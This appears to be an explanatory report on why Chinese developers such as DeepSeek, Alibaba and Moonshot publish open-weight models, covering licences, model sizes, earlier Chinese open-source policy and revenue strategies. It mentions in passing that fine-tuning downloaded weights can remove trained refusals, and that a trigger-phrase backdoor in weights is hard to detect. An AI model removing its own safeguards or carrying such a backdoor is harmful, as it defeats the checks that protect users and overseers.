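# Why China releases open-weight AI models, and how it weighs the risks

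## What is an open-weight model, and which Chinese companies release them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published by its developer for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access to those models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the field on 3 December 2026 and reported that the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

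### What a download allows

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm turns billions or trillions of these dials a little at a time until the system can predict text well. To produce an answer, fairly standard software runs the user's words through the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the cost of a model goes into producing the weights, which hold nearly all of its learned ability.

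Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, even offline, so confidential data stays in-house. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, to produce a derivative model with altered weights. People's Daily describes two cases in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The screen maker BOE combined Chinese open models with its production-line data to build a model for its factories, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. If the licence permits, those who have the weights can also distribute copies or become an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access.

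Open-weight models come with different licences, some more restrictive than others. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, describes a scale from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download on a variety of terms. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, two standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. Moonshot added a condition to Kimi K2's licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Earlier terms were tighter. In 2024, for example, Alibaba limited the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models to research.

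### What the developer gives up

A company cannot take back an open-weight model after publishing it. Moonshot can remove the Kimi files from Hugging Face, the American website where most developers post and download models, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. Those copies will still run if the company finds a dangerous flaw, goes bankrupt or receives an order from a regulator. The owner of a closed model keeps control over access to it. In 2026, for example, ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance when Hollywood studios threatened legal action (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

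The developer also loses the ability to monitor users. Companies usually sell closed models through an API, an interface that carries each request from the customer's software to the company's servers. The company can log those requests, notice a pattern of abuse and close the account. When a model runs on someone else's machine, the developer receives no requests. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central data source shows how far open models have spread. Governments also struggle to measure this. In a joint report published in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

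Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and it can run filters on its servers that scan inputs and outputs. People who download the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and they can weaken or erase the trained refusals, which are stored in the weights, by fine-tuning the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and the developer may sue if it learns of a breach, but it has no technical means of stopping one.

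### One word for open source, one for safety and security

Open-source software is software whose human-readable code anyone may study, change and share. Weights don't fit that definition well, because they are a list of numbers that doesn't show how the developer produced them. "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source,'" the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American. On the stricter view, an open-source model would also come with its training data and training code. Few companies release all of that, and researchers still dispute how much a developer must disclose. The four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled came with weights, architecture, code and technical reports, but the study lists no training data among the released materials.

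In Chinese, one word, *kaiyuan* (开源, literally "open source"), covers both open source and open weights. In November 2026, TMTPost wrote in *阿里正式发布Qwen4* that Alibaba would release the small and medium models of its new series as *kaiyuan*, which in practice means downloadable weights. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, tells its English readers that "open source" refers primarily to open weights when applied to AI models. Praise for *kaiyuan* in a Chinese policy document may therefore refer to an operating system, a language model, or both.

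*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the word for national security, cybersecurity and biological dangers. Chinese writers also use it for "AI safety", meaning keeping a model from causing accidental harm or escaping human control. An official who warns of the *anquan* risks of open models could be worried about any of these, so readers need the context to tell which.

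### Parameters, active parameters and compute

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which here means the same as weights. A model with more parameters needs more memory. Baidu published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which has 280 billion parameters, in two number formats. FP8 uses one byte per parameter and BF16 uses two, so the model takes up about 280 gigabytes in FP8 or 560 in BF16, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. Meinhardt and colleagues mention much smaller models, with around one billion parameters, that run on a phone.

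Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into many blocks, the "experts". A small component, the router, selects a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the selected experts and the shared parts of the network process that token, and their parameters are called the active parameters. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active, according to ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). The machine must still hold all 280 billion in memory because the next token may need different experts, but each token takes about as much arithmetic as it would in a 14-billion-parameter model.

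The table gives the sizes of six Chinese open-weight models. The figures for the first four come from Meinhardt and colleagues, and those for ERNIE come from ChinaTechNews. The figures for Qwen3.8-Max come from a post on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
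|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 (largest) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Baidu | November 2026 | 280 billion | 14 billion | 5.0% |

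Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the developer spent on training. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per active parameter per training token: about two to process the token and four to work out how each parameter should change. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 33.5 trillion tokens, so

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (33.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is in the usual range for Chinese open models. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and Meinhardt and colleagues see the Chinese preference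 for mixture of experts as partly a response to the resulting shortage.

### The companies

Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build their own models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Eight developers matter most for this report.

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes the weights of its flagship models.
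- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, publishes many small and medium Qwen models and usually keeps the largest, the "Max" models, closed. Qwen3.8-Max was the first exception. Its successor Qwen4-Max is closed again, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported.
- Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its flagship Kimi models, though it may sell access first: in July 2026 it planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after the launch.
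- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a spin-out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, publishes its main GLM models, several of them under the MIT License or similarly free terms.
- MiniMax, another start-up, has published large language models such as M2, which Hugging Face, in *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, counts among the leading Chinese mixture-of-experts models.
- Baidu, the search company, sold only closed access to its flagships for years and now mixes the two. It opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, and in November 2026 published two ERNIE 5.5 Flash models, the second of which TechNode covered in *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).
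- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was selling its flagship Hunyuan language models only through its cloud in early 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. The language models it does publish carry licences that Interconnects, in *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, calls very strict and unusual for a Chinese company.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes selectively. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists a coding model, a model that interprets screen interfaces and a test dataset.

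The start-ups thus tend to release the weights of their best models, while the conglomerates are more selective. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute part of the difference to resources. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have little spare computing power, so each concentrates on one flagship model. Alibaba's cloud business lets it maintain a whole range. Several companies changed their approach more than once during 2026.

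### DeepSeek-R1

The practice started outside China. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, made open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama. The balance shifted towards China on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek trained it to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which helps most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1-preview, the previous September, but kept its weights private and hid its full reasoning, whereas anyone could read R1's steps. DeepSeek published a technical report two days later. It also used R1's output to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This technique, called distillation, gave people with modest hardware some of R1's ability.

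Within days, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock-market history. Investors had assumed that a model this good required American budgets and unlimited access to the best chips. Specialists were less surprised because they had followed DeepSeek for some time and knew some of its methods. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues attribute its appeal to the fact that it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs.

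Inside China, R1's effect on other companies outlasted the stock-market shock. R1 had shown that a little-known company could become world-famous by giving away its best model. The start-up StepFun, which had sold closed models, switched to open releases after R1, according to Interconnects. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the loudest defenders of closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 five months after R1. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the success of freely licensed models put competitive pressure on other developers to release theirs openly too.

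### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Raschka measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, an American closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, compared with 130 days for R1 at its release. It grows by a day each day until a stronger open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

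Other estimates range from three months to a year, and much of the variation comes from what each one measures. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also arrived at four months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions are public, which is probably one reason the estimates differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six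 months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Percentages are harder to interpret because they don't measure how much less the weaker model can do. A few points at the top of a scale may separate a model that finishes a long task from one that fails halfway. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, in December.

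The gap also varies by task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, found recent Chinese open models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Long attacks are harder for them. In a joint British and American test published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. All these comparisons leave out models that the American companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger than the released models show.

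## How did the Chinese state promote open source before large language models?

The Chinese state began funding open-source software about 25 years before DeepSeek published R1. At first it wanted an alternative to Microsoft Windows, and later it also wanted software and chip designs that American sanctions could not cut off. Officials gave subsidies, steered government purchasing and set up industry bodies, with mixed results.

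### Red Flag and Kylin

*China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) traces Chinese open-source policy back to Red Flag Linux, an operating system based on the open-source Linux. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched it with government money to replace Windows, and the first version appeared in 1999. One motive was security. *Raising the Red Flag*, in Linux Journal, reported that Microsoft would not tell Chinese officials what was inside Windows. Another motive was cost. eWeek reported an industry estimate that 90 percent of the software in use in China was pirated, and legal copies of Windows were expensive even for the government.

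From late 2004 the central government asked provinces and cities to replace their pirated software with legal software, which created an opportunity for Linux. Taft (2005), in *Chinas Red Flag Sees Desktop as Linux Battlefield*, interviewed a vice president of Red Flag, who said Linux had about 30 percent of desktops and Microsoft had 60. He apparently meant the computers in this purchasing drive, and he had reason to overstate the Linux share because his company sold Linux.

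Few other people switched. In 2014 the academy's software institute estimated that all home-grown operating systems combined had less than 1 percent of the Chinese market, according to the South China Morning Post. Red Flag never earned more than 10 million yuan (about $1.6 million) a year. It declared bankruptcy in June 2014, apparently because the government had cut its subsidies.

Linux's low price probably meant little to people who paid nothing for pirated Windows. Software companies also rarely wrote applications or drivers for systems with so few users, and the lack of software put off new ones. NeoKylin, another Chinese system, could not run QQ, the country's most popular messaging service. A government engineer who had used Red Flag called it "politically correct, even cool sometimes, but quite exhausting". Security suffered too, because bugs in a little-used system can go unfixed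 for years.

The National University of Defense Technology started Kylin, the system from which NeoKylin descends, in 2001 under a state research programme, for use by the military and government. It was less home-grown than its sponsors had hoped. In 2006 an anonymous student compared its core with that of FreeBSD, an American open-source system, and found them 99.45 percent alike. Later that year, one of Kylin's developers confirmed that it came from FreeBSD. Later versions use Linux.

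In 2014 the government barred public agencies and state-owned companies from installing Windows 8 and offered them domestic systems through its procurement service. By 2019 Kylin and NeoKylin held about 90 percent of the government market. Dell reported in 2015 that 42 percent of the computers it sold in China ran NeoKylin, though the figure doesn't measure how many buyers kept it. A 2022 directive, Document 79, went further and ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign proprietary software with Chinese versions by 2027, according to *China's Use of Foreign Open-Source Software, and How to Counter It* in The Strategist. Purchasing rules could put Linux in government offices, but the state had no similar control over what people used at home.

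### Alliances, and who deserves the credit

The state also organised the industry. *China's Open-Source Tech Development* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) lists a series of alliances. The information-industry ministry founded the first in 2004 to promote Linux, and its members included IBM and HP. An alliance for cloud computing followed in 2012. In 2014, officials of the ministry's successor, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), promoted OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud data centres, among state-owned companies.

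Observers disagree about how much these efforts mattered. Arcesati and Meinhardt describe a movement that grew out of state policy experiments and was taken up in earnest by companies only later. According to the technology blog Interconnected, the movement's first major phase began with engineers who had technical problems to solve, not with a government proclamation.

The adoption figures don't show whether the policy worked. A survey by a think tank under MIIT found that 87.4 percent of Chinese companies used open-source technology in 2019, but MIIT itself estimated in 2021 that 99 percent of companies worldwide used open-source software. Only 23.6 percent of the Chinese companies had staff and procedures for managing it. Chinese programmers did become large contributors, making 9.67 percent of open-source contributions in 2020 on GitHub, the American website where most of the world's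 programmers share code. Only Americans contributed more, at 22.7 percent.

### "Open source and open" in the 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the last of the plan's four basic principles as "open-source and open". Under this principle, the State Council asked companies, universities and research institutes to innovate jointly and share the results. It also wanted military and civilian researchers to exchange technology, and Chinese researchers to take part in AI development abroad.

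In 2017 the phrase meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances across sectors, not the release of language model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Google paper behind today's language models had only just appeared, and that the drafters could not have known where it would lead. The government had promised support for open-source software and hardware platforms in an earlier AI plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

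The main open-source AI products of the time were deep-learning frameworks, which are toolkits for building and training neural networks. Baidu published China's first, PaddlePaddle, in 2016. By 2021, more than 1.9 million developers and 84,000 companies used it, according to Arcesati and Meinhardt. In a comparison of GitHub projects, however, it trailed Google's TensorFlow by a factor of eight, and its use was falling. A later study by MERICS (2025), a Berlin think tank on China, found that the state left frameworks largely to the big technology companies and gave its heaviest support to semiconductors.

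### Huawei, Iran and the fear of being cut off

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, on a trade blacklist that bars American companies from supplying it without a licence. Huawei could still use the open-source core of Android, Google's phone system, but it lost Google's apps and app store, and Android phones are hard to sell outside China without them. Chinese open-source work became more urgent from then on, according to The Economist's *Why China is giving away its technology for free*.

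Two months later, Chinese programmers learned that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had cut off users in Iran to comply with American sanctions. In June 2020, students at Chinese universities that the US government had blacklisted for military ties lost access to MATLAB, a commercial program for mathematics and engineering.

Arcesati and Meinhardt note that American export controls largely spared open-source code, apart from encryption, so a Chinese company could keep using Linux even if relations with Washington worsened. Services around the code, such as app stores and hosting sites, were more vulnerable because the American companies that ran them could close accounts. The next round of Chinese policy therefore focused on building domestic versions of those services.

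### OpenAtom, OpenHarmony and openEuler

Large open-source projects usually belong to a non-profit foundation, so that no single company controls the code. China had no such foundation until June 2020, when Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and more than thirty others set up the OpenAtom Foundation in Beijing. It holds projects' intellectual property, raises money for them and helps new ones start.

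OpenAtom is formally a non-governmental charity supervised by MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Cheung (2024), in *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy*, argues that it works as an arm of the state. His stronger evidence is that the foundation's charter accepts the Party's "comprehensive leadership", its Party branch answers to a Party committee inside an MIIT agency, and its chairmen have come from MIIT. He also notes that a third of its employees in 2022 were Party members and another 11.9 percent belonged to the Party's youth league, but this is weak evidence by itself, since many educated Chinese join the Party for their careers. On the other hand, most of the 2024 board came from companies, and the American chipmaker Intel was a leading donor.

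Huawei supplied the two flagship projects. OpenHarmony is the open version of HarmonyOS, the system Huawei built to replace Android. Huawei hoped outside developers would write apps for it and other manufacturers would install it. By 2021 HarmonyOS ran on new products from the appliance maker Joyoung and the carmaker BAIC, and by 2024 OpenHarmony ran on devices from phones to cars. openEuler is a version of Linux for servers that state-owned companies in energy, telecoms and finance have adopted. MIIT told the national legislature in 2022 that open-source foundations, beginning with OpenAtom, were part of its effort to improve Chinese mobile operating systems.

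### Gitee

In the summer of 2020, MIIT chose Gitee to replace GitHub and build an "independent, open-source hosting platform for China". The Shenzhen company Open Source China had started Gitee in 2013, and Huawei and Baidu later invested in it. In *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative*, Borak called it a plan B in case Chinese developers lost access to GitHub.

Gitee grew quickly, but GitHub kept its lead. In early 2021 Gitee had about 5 million registered members and GitHub had 56 million. A year later Gitee had 8 million and GitHub had 83 million, so GitHub's lead had narrowed only from about eleven to one to about ten to one. Gitee's users were nearly all in China, and many of its projects were copies of projects on GitHub. Most Chinese programmers had little reason to switch while GitHub still worked and programmers elsewhere used it. Red Flag had faced the same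 difficulty in drawing users away from Windows.

### RISC-V, the hardware parallel

Every processor has an instruction set, the basic commands it can carry out. Intel and the British company Arm own the most common ones, so chip designers need their permission to use them. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use free of charge, and the organisation that publishes it falls outside American export controls.

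Shanghai's city government helped found a RISC-V industry consortium in September 2018 and offered subsidies to companies that worked with the design. Two months later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences formed a second alliance, whose members included Huawei and Tencent. Like Linux, RISC-V was attractive because nobody can withdraw a published design. Experts cited by Arcesati and Meinhardt in 2021 thought it could take many years for RISC-V to compete with Intel's general-purpose chips.

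### The five-year plan of 2021

In March 2021 open source entered China's national five-year plan for the first time, according to Cheung. Plans for individual sectors had mentioned it since at least December 2016, but the national plan sets priorities for the whole government. In a short passage, translated by CSET, the government promises to support open-source communities, improve the legal rules for open source, and encourage companies to open up their source code and hardware designs.

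MIIT added details in its software plan that November. The ministry aimed for two or three open-source communities with international influence and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025. It also wanted more foundations, domestic code-hosting sites, open-source licences that fit Chinese law, and security checks on open-source components. Leading companies were to start projects in seven fields, including AI. Interconnected counted 27 uses of the term "open source" in the plan.

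According to TechRadar, in *China set to embrace open source in new software push*, MIIT complained of too few foundations, a weak open-source culture and inadequate policy support. The European Commission's open-source observatory wrote in its *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* that Beijing concentrated more on industrial support than European governments did.

### Gitee puts its code under review

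In May 2022 Gitee hid its users' public projects. It announced that staff would review each one by hand before making it public again, and would also review every new project. The company said it had been "forced out of necessity" and gave no further reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*. Many people assumed the government had ordered the review, as Open Source For You reported in *How Censoring Open Source Coders In China Could Backfire*, but neither Gitee nor the authorities confirmed it.

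The software engineer Hao Peiqiang told the South China Morning Post that the review went against the basic principle of open source. He also thought it was easy to explain, because every Chinese platform that publishes content must check it, and a code file can contain ordinary text, including text that the authorities dislike. Chinese programmers had already used GitHub to share tools for getting round internet censorship and to archive posts about Covid-19 that censors had deleted. Beijing had briefly blocked the site in 2013, which caused an outcry among programmers, and then tolerated it because the industry depended on it.

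Gitee had no such protection, since it was a Chinese company under Chinese law. The ministry had backed it as a refuge from American sanctions, but programmers who moved there to avoid the risk of an American ban were certain to face Chinese content rules. Gitee kept growing despite the review and had 12 million users by the end of 2023, though registrations don't show how many people published original work there.

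### From code to weights

Much of this policy carried over to AI models. Officials still use the 2017 phrase, which Webster says now refers to open weights but keeps its broader meaning. OpenAtom has helped draft a national standard for platforms that host open-source models, according to China Policy, an advisory firm. Companies still do most of the technical work. They first built on foreign open models such as Llama and then released their own, much as an earlier generation had started from Linux and FreeBSD.

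The security argument for open source fits models less well than it fits software. Chinese leaders had promoted open source partly as a defence against backdoors, hidden entrances through which a foreign intelligence agency could get into a system. As OSW's *Open code, closed system* (2025) explains, public code makes a backdoor much easier to find. A programmer can read the code line by line, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way. If someone has trained a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the change is spread over millions of numbers, none of which looks suspicious. Testers can only try many prompts and hope to hit the right one. A ministry that downloads a foreign model is safe from having it switched off, but can't check it the way it could check Linux.

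Collaboration also works differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. Hao said of the state's approach to Gitee that open source "is not about code" but about the people who develop it. Linux improves because programmers around the world send in corrections, which its maintainers add to the shared version. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune their own copies, but the developer rarely merges their changes into the original. The next version usually comes from the same company, which has the data and chips to train it.

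Open-weight models also change how content is controlled. Gitee's reviewers could open a file and look for forbidden text, but a file of weights contains only numbers, so reviewers have to prompt the model to find out what it will output.

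## What do Chinese companies gain by giving their models away?

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. A company that publishes such a model lets its competitors sell it. In return, the company gets publicity, foreign users who wouldn't trust a Chinese server, and customers for its other services. Since July 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba have also asked for a share of what other companies earn by hosting their largest models.

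### Reputation and hiring

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. It did so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding. In July 2026, Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times. In 2024, Z.ai's flagship model was also closed. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that DeepSeek-R1 changed the leaders' minds by showing them that an open model could make the company famous and still bring in API income. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes his advice to "expand the cake first".

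Fame helps companies attract investors. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). It reached $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). By September, investors valued the company at $50 billion, about 170 times its June recurring revenue. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives similar valuations for DeepSeek (about $74 billion) and Z.ai ($66 billion). Good closed models might also have attracted investors, so open release can't fully explain these valuations.

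Releasing models openly probably also helps companies hire, though this is harder to document. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more of a cultural practice than a commercial one and that contributing to it "earns us respect". Respect among engineers would make it easier to recruit them, especially those who want other researchers to see their work.

### Trust abroad

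Li also said that a Chinese company can't enter the American market without being open, because "people just don't accept your API". Some companies won't send their documents and code to a Chinese server. With open weights, they can run the model themselves or pay an American host.

Landay, the Stanford computer scientist, warned in Scientific American that users might not know what is in an open-weight model or whether it sends their data back to its developer. Weights can't send data by themselves, but the software used to run them can. On the download page for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI instructs users of one popular software library to turn on a setting that runs code supplied with the model, though customers can read that code before running it.

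### Outside developers

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in August 2025 that publishing the weights does not improve the base model but does help the company find customers. For example, he said, a start-up could build a very good AI agent for legal work by training Kimi K2 further with its own tools, and Moonshot wouldn't have to learn anything about law.

Outsiders also make models easier to run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, describes a new layer of groups that compress and repackage other people's models. Three of these groups accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads on Hugging Face.

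*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. Kevin Xu of Interconnected explains more specifically that Chinese laboratories build on each other's published models, so they don't all pay for the same work. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compares them to a study group. But a company can learn from its competitors' models without publishing its own, so Xu's point is a better explanation of why openness suits the industry than of why any one company chooses it.

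### Other companies' chips

Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it ran out of computing capacity. It had already run short after K2.5, when some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in return for priority. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights "unlocks" the chips other companies have bought. Those companies can then serve the customers Moonshot has to turn away.

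Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that Chinese companies release open-weight models because they are short of chips. They point out that Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and publishes the most models, while start-ups with fewer chips have often tried to sell closed access first. They also note that Meta released Llama openly without facing export controls, and they cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, whose older chips are good enough to run most models.

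These are good reasons to think scarcity is not the main cause everywhere. But the Alibaba example is weaker than it looks, because until August 2026 the company kept its largest models, which need the most hardware, on its own servers. Moonshot also can't benefit from a cloud provider's idle chips unless that provider can run Kimi, which open weights allow.

### API and cloud sales

Developers can still sell access to a model after publishing it. For example, the Kimi K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, and few customers have the hardware to run them. Luong compares two models that had the same score on a composite index in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Luong attributes the low Chinese prices partly to the fact that customers in China are less willing to pay for software. Open weights probably hold prices down too, since any host can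 try to undercut the developer.

Alibaba can also make money by selling the computing power people use to run its models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for training and inference, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. In the quarter to September 2025, the company's cloud revenue grew 34 percent from a year earlier, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who use free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid cloud, but the growth figures don't separate these developers from other customers. Tsai has also said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit that description much better than Alibaba does.

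Cheap open models also hurt competitors. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6, a closed American model released on the same day. American laboratories pay for much of their research with API sales, so lower prices leave them less to spend on the next model. Chinese companies face the same pressure from each other. Kotasthane and colleagues describe a price war among hundreds of them, in which open release became the normal way to survive.

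### Licences that claim a share of the revenue

An inference provider could host Kimi K2 without paying Moonshot. Its licence required only that very large products display the model's name. Moonshot kept that rule for Kimi K3 and added one for companies that sell "model as a service", which means letting customers run or fine-tune a model with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

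The limit applies to all of a company's revenue, so a large cloud provider exceeds it before selling any access to K3. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low". Companies can still use K3 internally for free, build it into a specific feature of a product, or pass requests on to another host.

The licence doesn't set a price. In talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Moonshot was asking for up to 30 percent of K3 revenue, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (August 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had yet to agree on the split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens. Audits matter because Moonshot can't see what happens on another company's servers. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies.

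Alibaba set similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max in August. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* puts the revenue limit at $50 million and reports that the rule also covers "AI work assistants". Alibaba released a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the Max licence "a platform play, not a gift". Alibaba had previously charged for its cloud but let other companies host its open models for free.

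These contracts carry a legal risk. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat the download of a public model as an exchange of information, which the government would struggle to ban. But Interconnected points out that a signed contract with regular payments is plainly a business transaction, and American sanctions or technology rules could block it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

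### Who earns what when another company hosts the model

Suppose a software company sends 100 billion input tokens a month to Kimi K3 through an American host. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found seven companies offering K3 when the weights came out, most of them at $3 per million input tokens. The monthly bill would be

100,000 million tokens × $3 per million = $300,000.

This example leaves out the separate charge that hosts make for text the model produces. The table shows who would receive the money, assuming Moonshot charges the same price and a large host pays Moonshot the full 30 percent.

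| Where the customer runs K3 | Customer pays for access | Host receives | Moonshot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | $300,000 | – | $300,000 |
| Large host with a 30 percent deal | $300,000 | $210,000 | $90,000 |
| Host below the revenue limit | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Customer's own servers, internal use | $0 | – | $0 |

When another company hosts K3, that company also pays for the chips, electricity and staff, so Moonshot's $90,000 is nearly all profit.

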